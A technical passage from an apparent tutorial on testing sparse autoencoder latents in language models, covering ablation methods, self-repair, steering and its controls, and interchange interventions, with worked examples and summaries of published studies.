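Suppose a latent has value $f_i(h)$ at the activation $h$, and its decoder direction is $d_i$. Replacing its value with $r$ changes the activation to

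$$h' = h - \big(f_i(h) - r\big)\,d_i .$$

Setting $r = 0$ subtracts the latent's whole contribution and leaves everything else unchanged, including the SAE error term. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gets the same result by encoding the activation, setting the chosen latents to zero, decoding, and adding the original error back.

Keeping the error term when removing a latent ensures that the change in output comes only from that latent. In the toy SAE from the first section, the activation (2.0, −0.5) had a reconstruction of (1.8, −0.3) and an error of (0.2, −0.2). Removing latent 1, which has value 1.8 and direction (1, 0), gives (0.2, −0.5). If the model's output is the first coordinate minus the second, it falls from 2.5 to 0.7, a change of −1.8. Dropping the error term as well would lower the output to 0.3, and the extra change of −0.4 would come from the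 missing error term.

The replacement value can come from several places, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares.

| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | The value on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | The value on a matched input with one thing changed |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss |

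*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, because nothing makes it neutral. Zero is a better choice for most SAE latents, since they are off on most tokens, but not for those that are almost always on.

Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual activations, but they remove only information that varies across the reference set, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If a French latent has a value of 3 on every text in the reference set because every text is French, mean ablation leaves it at 3 and doesn't test whether the model needs it. Mean ablation also slightly activates a rare latent on tokens where it was off. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens with a value of 5 has a mean of 0.05, so the edit adds 0.05 on the other 99%.

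The edit should normally cover every token where the latent fires, since a latent may act only from earlier tokens, as many did in Guo and colleagues' tests. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing a latent in an image classifier had almost no effect when it was suppressed only at the location where it was most active. Suppressing it everywhere had a larger effect, but still too small to change any prediction.

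Researchers usually measure the target logit, the model's raw score for the target token before conversion to a probability. They should also measure the loss and some unrelated outputs. If removing a French latent lowers the scores of French and English words equally, the edit has damaged the model generally.

### Comparison latents and multiple tests

A large effect from removing latents is weak evidence that the model needs them unless removing similar latents has a smaller effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares each selected set with equally large sets of latents that fire about as often and as strongly. On one task, removing nine selected latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing comparison sets left it at 93.6% on average. The drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across SAEs and tasks.

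The researcher should choose latents on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise, a latent may seem important only because its effect happened to be large on the prompts used to choose it. Testing many latents also produces false positives. At a 5% significance level, testing 16,384 latents that have no effect would give about 820 false positives.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher chooses five latents and removes each one on new prompts. For each, the researcher also removes, one at a time, 199 comparison latents matched for frequency and strength. The p-value is the share of all 200 latents, including the tested one, whose removal lowers the target logit at least as much as removing the tested latent does.

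| Latent | Change in target logit | Average change in other logits (size) | Comparison latents with as large a drop | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Months | −0.45 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Chess | −0.30 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Cooking | −0.12 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Birds | −0.01 | 0.01 | 119 | 0.600 | 0.05 |

The limits come from the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $k$th a limit of $0.05 \times k/m$. It accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every smaller one. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of accepted results should be false on average.

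Here the first three latents pass after the correction. The cooking latent would have passed without the correction. The chess latent passes, but removing it changes other logits almost as much as the target, so its effect isn't specific to chess. The bird latent may be unnecessary, or the test may have failed to detect its role.

### Why removing a needed latent may do nothing

The concept may be spread over several latents. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of AI assistants' personas, describes a preliminary check in which removing one latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to influence. Splitting can spread a concept this way, and so can what Zhang and Wang call sharding, where several latents write much the same direction but fire in different contexts. They give the example of two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one for contexts with "the" and the other for possessives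 such as "whose". If one is removed, the other still writes that direction wherever it fires.

The remedy is to remove related latents separately and then together. If either of two latents is enough for the right answer, the model fails only when both are removed, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. If the model needs both latents, removing either one makes it fail, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

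*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes a companion study in which Kendiukhov removed 20 pairs of latents, each pair from the same biological pathway. Removing both latents always had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, with a median ratio of 0.74. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but if one latent compensated for the loss of the other, the ratio would be above 1. The latents' effects overlapped but were still detectable when the latents were removed one at a time.

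Later layers can also compensate for a removal, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time as a 7-billion-parameter model recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less.

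Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

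Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalization. Before computing logits, a model divides the final activation by a factor that grows with the activation's size. Removing a component that points the same way as the rest makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits, even if no later component responds to the removal.

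Comparing the direct effect with the total effect can reveal self-repair. Researchers can also cut individual paths through the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing attention heads that retrieve information made selected backup heads contribute more, but cutting only the direct path between the retrieval and backup heads did not. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of tokens the model is already predicting, did suppress the answer less after the cut. Both changes can hide the effect of a removal, but they arise through different routes.

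*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent compensation is usually opposition that existed before the ablation. Suppose an earlier neuron adds 2.0 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the earlier one adds. Removing the earlier neuron takes 2.0 off the score but restores the 1.0 that the later neuron had been subtracting, even though the later neuron still follows the same rule.

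They tested this on a true-or-false task in four language models. They changed the signal from one or two important neurons by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. Within that range, a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. A component that switched on only after a removal would have produced a bend instead of a straight line. The result covers one task, and the researchers chose components whose weights pointed to words about truth or falsity, so other forms of self-repair may still exist.

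Layers also often oppose each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer partly reversed the output of the one before it in five of seven model families. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the next layer cancels what a latent captures, removing the latent also removes the cancellation, so the output hardly changes. In that case, the test correctly shows that the final output doesn't depend on the latent.

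These studies of compensation removed layers, heads or neurons, so it is unclear how much models compensate for the loss of a single SAE latent.

### Why removing an unneeded latent may do damage

An ablation can create an activation that never occurs in the model's normal use. The output may then change because the activation is unusual, even if the missing information was unimportant. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, a neuron's value on true statements is 1, its value on false statements is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If a neuron has a value of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, the midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives a dose of −2, well past the value for a false statement. If a latent is already zero on false statements, the same edit gives a dose of −1, which is within the natural range.

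Using values from real inputs avoids some of these problems, but those values can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation. Suppose the model always represents "starts with S" when it represents the word "short". Removing only the "starts with S" feature then creates a combination that the later layers have never received.

One control is to make an equally large change that is unrelated to the latent. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablating a block of a vision model with edits that have the same size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. For an SAE, this would mean subtracting a random vector of the same length at the same tokens. If that does as much damage as removing the latent, the original result isn't evidence that the model needs that latent in particular.

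Controls are worth matching on more than the size of the edit. Removing a latent can also remove a feature it has absorbed, and that loss can produce the effect, so the latent's label may name the wrong cause even when the damage is real.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether a latent that points in the right direction also has the right effect. The test used a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. After training, the model represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten.

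Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the model, each with 128 latents. One had four active latents per input and matched the features well. The other had 13 and was deliberately poor. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction was closest, presented the feature alone, and set that latent to zero. The score was the drop in the feature's output divided by the average size of the change in the other outputs.

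In the good SAE, the median score was 169, so the typical removal was highly specific, but two of the 22 removals had no effect. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 removals had no effect because those latents never fired when the feature was present, so they were already zero.

The 17 latents often match their features less closely than Bal's abstract reports. The abstract puts their cosine with those features at 0.90 or more, but the detailed results name only one that high, at 0.92. On average, just 11% of features had a match that close in SAEs with 13 active latents. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results repeatable. In the degraded SAE, 18 features then had a match of at least 0.90, and three of those latents were inert (17%). In the good SAE, two of 22 were inert (9%), the same counts as before. The rerun is better evidence about close matches, but each SAE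 was trained only once for it.

A latent's encoder and decoder are separate, so the latent can point in the right direction and still not fire. Suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ has these two latents, and a feature produces the activation (2, 0).

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value before TopK | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.44) | 2 | Yes |

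Suppose latent A's decoder direction matches the feature perfectly, but the SAE allows only one active latent, and that is always latent B. Removing A does nothing because A is never active. Adding a multiple of A's decoder direction would still strengthen the feature, because steering bypasses the encoder. In Bal's first degraded SAE, the median ablation score was zero but the median steering score was 21.

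All five inert close matches in the rerun had another cause, which was that the toy model had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The good SAE learned one latent for both, which fired on every example of feature 1 and never on feature 8, because its activation can't be negative. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching, so the latent counted as a near-perfect match for both. Adding a negative multiple of the latent's direction raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310, and the four similar cases scored between 143 and 261.

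Those five cases would disappear if Bal required a positive cosine, because the opposite-facing latent would no longer count as a match and the SAE would have failed to find the feature. They still show that a direction can work very well for steering even when its latent doesn't indicate that the concept is present, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor a concept. Checking whether a latent fires on examples of the concept takes little computation and would have caught every inert latent in the audit.

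Bal also tried the method on a public GPT-2 SAE with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that expressed it and eight that didn't. Seven concepts had a match after Bal lowered the required cosine to 0.5, and one of the seven latents was inert. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval for the inert rate runs from below 1% to about 58%. Bal recorded activations only at the last token, so a latent that fired only earlier in the prompt would have counted as inert.

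### Removing latents for single tokens

The largest of these tests covers latents that appear to have a very simple meaning. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million latents from public SAEs for six language models. They looked for latents tied to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle". For the ablations, they selected latents whose decoder directions were unusually close to a single token's embedding.

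They removed each latent wherever it fired in 4,096 passages, measured the change in its token's logit, and compared this with the effect of removing latents that had similar average activations. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the logit fell significantly more than in the comparisons in 178 of 208 layer conditions, where a condition is one layer of one model with one type of SAE. The table's last column gives the share of latents whose removal left the token's rank no worse than about twice its original value.

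| Model and SAEs | Significant layers | Median logit change | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
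| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

This is good evidence that many of the latents affect the output, but most of the effects are tiny. If other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of a token by about 0.2%. The typical effect in Llama-3.1-8B was much larger, lowering the odds by about 31%.

The measure is also weak evidence of whether the model needs the latent to predict well. When a latent fires on the word "Manhattan", the logit for "Manhattan" is the model's score for the same word coming next. The word rarely repeats immediately, so lowering that logit might even improve the prediction. Measuring the loss would show whether removing the latent makes the prediction better or worse.

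Some of the effect could come from selecting latents by their closeness to a token's embedding, because subtracting any vector close to the embedding may lower the token's score, whatever the latent's role. Cho and colleagues therefore also tested comparison latents that were as close to the embedding as they could find. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −1.91 for the single-token latents and −1.32 for the comparison latents, so closeness to the embedding may account for much of the effect there.

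On the Gemma models with Gemma Scope or BatchTopK SAEs, removing latents in late layers changed the final logit more, while removing them in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

### Comparing families of SAEs

Cho and colleagues conclude that a latent's causal role depends on the SAE family it comes from. They call LlamaScope latents locally redundant because the token's rank "recovers" 96% to 98% of the time. But they measured the rank at the layer where they ablated the latent, by applying the model's output weights directly to the edited activation, before any later layer had acted. "Recovers" therefore means that the rank stayed close to its original value, not that later layers repaired the damage.

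A stable rank also doesn't mean the latent is unimportant, because a token's logit can fall a long way without many other tokens overtaking it. Of the latents tested, LlamaScope latents in Llama-3.1-8B left their tokens' ranks unchanged most often when removed, but they also had the largest median effect on the final logit.

Cho and colleagues didn't compare LlamaScope with the other autoencoder families on the same base model, although the abstract describes the contrast that way. They ran LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other families only on Gemma and GPT-2. The difference could therefore come from the language models rather than the autoencoders.

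The same-model comparison is between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs on two Gemma models. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by token and layer, the token's rank stayed within the limit after removal 66% of the time for Gemma Scope and 68% for BatchTopK. Removing a BatchTopK latent changed the token's final rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope. In layer 22 of one model, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", changed the logit by −0.38 with Gemma Scope and by −2.72 with BatchTopK. The two SAEs agreed more closely on code and mathematical tokens than on function words.

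The cause of these differences is unclear. In a more controlled comparison at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, removing JumpReLU latents changed the rank more than removing TopK latents, so competition for a limited number of active places doesn't by itself explain BatchTopK's larger effects. Sparsity also mattered within the TopK design, where reducing the number of active latents from 100 to 25 increased the average logit change from −0.036 to −0.152. With fewer latents active, each one probably carries more of the activation.

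Single-token latents also seem to become rarer in larger models, with reported rates of 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Each rate is the number of single-token latents in all layers divided by the number of latents of any kind in one layer. GPT-2 Small's 364 single-token latents make up only 0.12% of the latents in all its layers.

The three models also differ in more than size. The GPT-2 SAEs have 32 latents per activation dimension, compared with about seven for Gemma-2-2B and fewer than five for Gemma-2-9B. Cho and colleagues found more single-token latents in wider dictionaries, so some of the decline may come from the SAEs. GPT-2 also has different training data and a different tokenizer, so only the two Gemma models are reasonably comparable. The near-zero rate in LlamaScope is even harder to interpret, because converting those SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU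 changed the activations that the detection method relied on.

### What it means for a latent to be necessary

Suppose a model answers correctly as long as its activation along a certain direction is at least 0.8, and on some prompt it is 2.0. One dictionary represents this with a single latent of value 2.0. Removing that latent makes the answer wrong, so it is necessary. A second dictionary for the same model uses two latents with the same direction and a value of 1.0 each. Removing either one leaves 1.0, so the answer stays correct and neither is necessary, although removing both makes it wrong.

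An ablation measures how the model responds to one particular edit. If subtracting a vector at certain tokens lowers a logit by 0.8, that is true regardless of which dictionary supplied the vector. Saying that the model needs the latent also suggests that the dictionary divides the activation the way the model does, which no single ablation can show.

Repeating the ablation with other SAEs tests whether the result depends on one dictionary. Li, who compared matched latents in image models, also counted how many of 640 latents had a match with nearly the same effect in all four other SAEs. The share was 8%, 33% or 58%, depending on the setting. When a latent's best match was poor, combining many latents from the other SAE rarely reproduced its effect either, so the splitting of one latent into several can't explain most of the failures.

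Removing a group of latents may give more consistent results across SAE seeds than removing one. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports tests of this with four seeds on a physics model that predicts its own error. Removing one latent raised the predicted log error by 0.19 to 0.61 depending on the seed, a threefold range, while removing the family of related latents raised it by 0.78 to 1.01. The evidence that this model's output depends on the family is therefore much less sensitive to the seed than any estimate for a single member.

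## Adding or swapping a latent's value to test what it controls

Removing a latent tests whether the model needs it. Researchers test what the latent controls by raising its value, or replacing it with the value it takes on another input, and checking whether the output changes as the latent's label predicts. Either change can produce the predicted output even if the model doesn't normally use the latent that way.

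### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation, usually at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i .$$

Latents differ in their typical values, so researchers often set the dose $\alpha$ to a multiple of the latent's peak value. If a French latent peaks at 6, a factor of 2 adds $12\,d_i$. A variant called clamping sets the latent's value to $\alpha$, which changes the activation by $(\alpha - f_i(h))\,d_i$. With $\alpha = 12$, a token where the latent is already at 5 receives only $7\,d_i$. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds the SAE error term back after clamping, as in a careful ablation.

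A single dose can be misleading because a small one may do nothing and a large one may wreck the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried 14 doses for each concept on two Gemma 2 chat models. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} .$$

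Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes it zero. Larger doses always made the models worse at following instructions. In earlier layers the concept rating rose with the dose and then fell, while in later layers it mostly kept rising. Wu and colleagues chose the best dose on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

A negative dose should have the opposite effect. It subtracts the same vector everywhere, including where the latent is off, so it can produce activations that would require the latent to have a negative value. Ablation subtracts only what the latent contributes, so it changes nothing where the latent is off.

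Adding almost any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what it writes, so steering experiments need random directions of equal length as a control. *Many Are My Names* describes such a test on Gemma-3-4B-IT, with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the latents' peak values. To pass, a direction had to show an effect in at least 10 of 12 responses for at least two of six combinations of prompt type and steering sign. The share of random directions that passed was 72% at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22, so passing this test is weak evidence that a latent is special.

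The kinds of effect were more informative. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no consistent effect across most of the combinations, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected latents. None of the 86 random directions that passed made personas and story characters behave like an AI assistant, while 15 of the 529 latents did. If random directions did this as often as latents at the same layers, we would expect three or four cases, so finding none is moderate evidence of a difference.

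Even a specific, well-controlled steering effect shows only that later layers respond when a researcher shifts the activation in that direction. This shift may never occur without intervention, as with the toy latents that could steer without firing. To show that the model normally uses the latent, a researcher also needs evidence that the latent varies on normal text and that the output depends on this variation.

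### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A latent can detect a concept in the input without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure the two roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each latent, they multiply its decoder direction by the model's output weights and list the 20 tokens whose scores rise most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

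For the output score, they steer the latent strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token from the list that now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p ,$$

and the output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of each model and output scores in the last third, and few latents scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it at a suitable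 strength produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in each steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. In later layers alone, the average started at about 0.8 and rose by less, so the score does more than pick out late layers. The test is partly circular, because both the output score and the measure of success count tokens from the same list.

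### How the effect varies between contexts

A fixed steering vector works best if a latent has much the same effect everywhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this by removing the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recording the change in every token's logit. If $\Delta_i$ is the vector of changes in context $i$, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k) .$$

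This is 1 if the removals always change the logits in the same direction. Removing a latent that helps the model copy words might lower the logit for "apple" in one context and "car" in another. Those changes have a cosine of 0, although the latent has the same function in both contexts.

The study analysed SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It found 239 cases in which a latent was almost always active during a task such as copying or applying a rule given in the prompt. Only three had one consistent output direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. In the rest, the effects were diffuse or fitted no defined pattern. Latents linked to the countries of cities had somewhat more structure. Among those with enough data, 14% to 36% showed some low-dimensional pattern, depending on the type of SAE, but only 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction.

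Steering with the other latents may still be useful. Suppose removing a latent always lowers the logit for "France" by 1, but also changes the rest of the vocabulary by a vector of length 3 that is unrelated from one context to the next. The cosine between two such effects is only 1/10, even though the effect on "France" is the same every time. The study also measured removal at natural strength, and adding a large amount of a latent could have more or less consistent effects.

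### The case for steering in both directions

*Many Are My Names* argues for steering latents both up and down instead of ablating them, because other latents or tokens can make up for a removed latent. Steering adds a signal, so this compensation can't mask the effect in the same way. Steering in both directions can also reveal a contrast. For example, raising two latents at layer 9 made stories and role-play more literary, while lowering them made characters sound like an AI assistant. One of the two fired in 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations but in every conversation where the user asked for a story.

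The study tested 11 latents with this kind of contrast, using smaller steering strengths. It measured how far steering each latent moved later activations along the line from the average assistant response to the average role-play response. It then compared the gap between positive and negative steering with the same gap for 40 random latents, adjusting for how closely each latent's direction matched the line. At each latent's best layer, the gap was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations above the expected value.

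The lower end of that range is weak evidence, since about one random latent in six would exceed 1.0 at any given layer if the gaps were normally distributed. The p-values, which are below one in a million at most layers, don't help much either, because they measure consistency across 40 prompts and not whether the latent is unusual compared with other latents.

Redundancy explains why ablating a latent can miss its role, but it doesn't show that steering has found that role. Steering hard along a direction might switch the model from assistant to storyteller even if that direction contributes little to the switch in normal use. Removing all the related latents together would test their contribution more directly.

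### Steering compared with prompting

Wu and colleagues compared steering with asking the model to include a concept. They took 500 concepts per layer from automatic labels for SAE latents. Three of the alternatives they tested use labelled examples: LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, ReFT-r1 trains one direction per concept, and difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The table also includes results from Arad and colleagues, who reran the SAE test on the larger model.

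| Method | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 | – |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 | – |

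Prompting did best by far, and even difference-in-means beat the SAE latents. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the average steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the distinction between latents that detect a concept and those that produce it.

Arad and colleagues report that filtering latents by output score makes SAE steering two to three times better, but this figure compares their filtered results with Wu and colleagues' unfiltered ones. Relative to their own unfiltered run, filtering improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. The result is good evidence that researchers can predict which latents will steer well, but weaker evidence that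 SAEs can steer towards any chosen concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen got similar scores with better labels. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept at most the 50 best matches and removed latents with very low output scores. On several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests poor labels were a large part of the original problem. The new labels may also have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them too.

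In other recent work, steering results also depended on the choice of latents and prompts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. Latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a trained probe worked about equally well, so it may help to include several pieces of a split feature. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) highlights an experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which the benefit of amplifying sentiment latents depended on the prompt template.

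These comparisons measure how useful steering is for controlling a model. Prompting can outperform steering even if the latents are real parts of the computation, since chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions. A latent can also steer well without being a unit of the model, because any direction that affects later layers may steer the output.

### Swapping in a value from another input

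An interchange intervention gives latents the values they take on another input. Let $h_b$ be the activation on the base input, $h_s$ the activation on the source input, and $G$ the group of latents to swap. The new activation is

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i \in G} \big(f_i(h_s) - f_i(h_b)\big)\,d_i .$$

Everything else, including the SAE error term, stays as it was on the base input. Each swapped latent gets a value it takes on real text, so the edit is usually more natural than setting a latent to several times its peak value. The combination of values can still be unusual, as with ablation.

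The researcher should predict the answer before making the swap. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as one in which a city determines a country and the country determines the answer. The researcher changes the country in this model to get a predicted answer, then swaps the latents and checks whether the network gives the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match.

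The *RAVEL* benchmark (2024) also tests whether other facts stay the same. Suppose the base prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the source prompt asks the same about Tokyo. If a group of latents represents only the country, swapping in their values from the Tokyo prompt should change the answer to Japan, but not the answers about Paris's language or continent. The table shows three possible outcomes.

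| Question about Paris | Normal answer | Predicted after swap | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan | Japan | France |
| Language | French | French | French | Japanese | French |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Europe | Asia | Europe |

Group A passes. Group B seems to carry the whole identity of the city, and Group C has no effect. If one score measures whether the intended change occurs and another measures whether other facts stay the same, Group B gets 1 and 0 while Group C gets 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so the two scores should be reported separately. The leak would be harder to see if the source were Madrid instead of Tokyo, because Group B would still give the right continent.

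*RAVEL* compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. Methods did better when they were trained to change one attribute while preserving the others. The best method learned a subspace of the activations instead of choosing among SAE latents.

A successful swap may involve a very large number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, an automatic search for latents that control a city's country selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents (roughly 20%) in a ReLU SAE and about 4% in a TopK SAE. Success with so many latents is little evidence about any one of them. The result should also be compared with that of a random dictionary, which can do about as well on this kind of test.

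Much smaller groups can work for grammar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, used one set of sentences to select 12 of 131,072 latents in Llama-3.1-8B. They then swapped those latents' values between other sentences with singular and plural subjects. After the swap, the model preferred the other sentence's verb, "is" or "are", in 175 of 304 cases.

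They also tested whether the result depends on how the SAE computes its latent values. Keeping the decoder fixed, they recalculated the values by least squares, using only latents that the encoder had switched on and requiring reconstruction to be at least as good. They then rescaled the new edits in two ways. When they matched the length of the original edit, 11 of the 175 successful swaps failed and one previously unsuccessful swap succeeded. When they matched how much the original edit changed the next-token probabilities, every result stayed the same, but this method uses the output it is trying to reproduce, which makes agreement easier. The result of an intervention can therefore depend on how one calculates the latent values and sets the edit's strength, as well as on the dictionary of directions.

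### The subspace illusion

A swap can produce exactly the predicted answer through a pathway that the model normally leaves inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that turns a number $x$ into a hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first entry and, on real inputs, depends only on the third. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry dormant because it could change the output but is always zero on real inputs.

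Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. A patch along a direction replaces the base activation's component in that direction with the source's.

| Patched direction | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First and second equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

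The last patch succeeds without changing the entry that carries the signal. The first entry differs between the inputs, and because the patched direction includes both the first and second entries, patching that difference also changes the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat the name of the one who gives something to the other. The right completion is the recipient's name. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction would remove the preference on average.

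| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction learned by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching a single direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that activation can't affect the output, because the MLP's output weights map them to zero. Removing this disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the order of the names.

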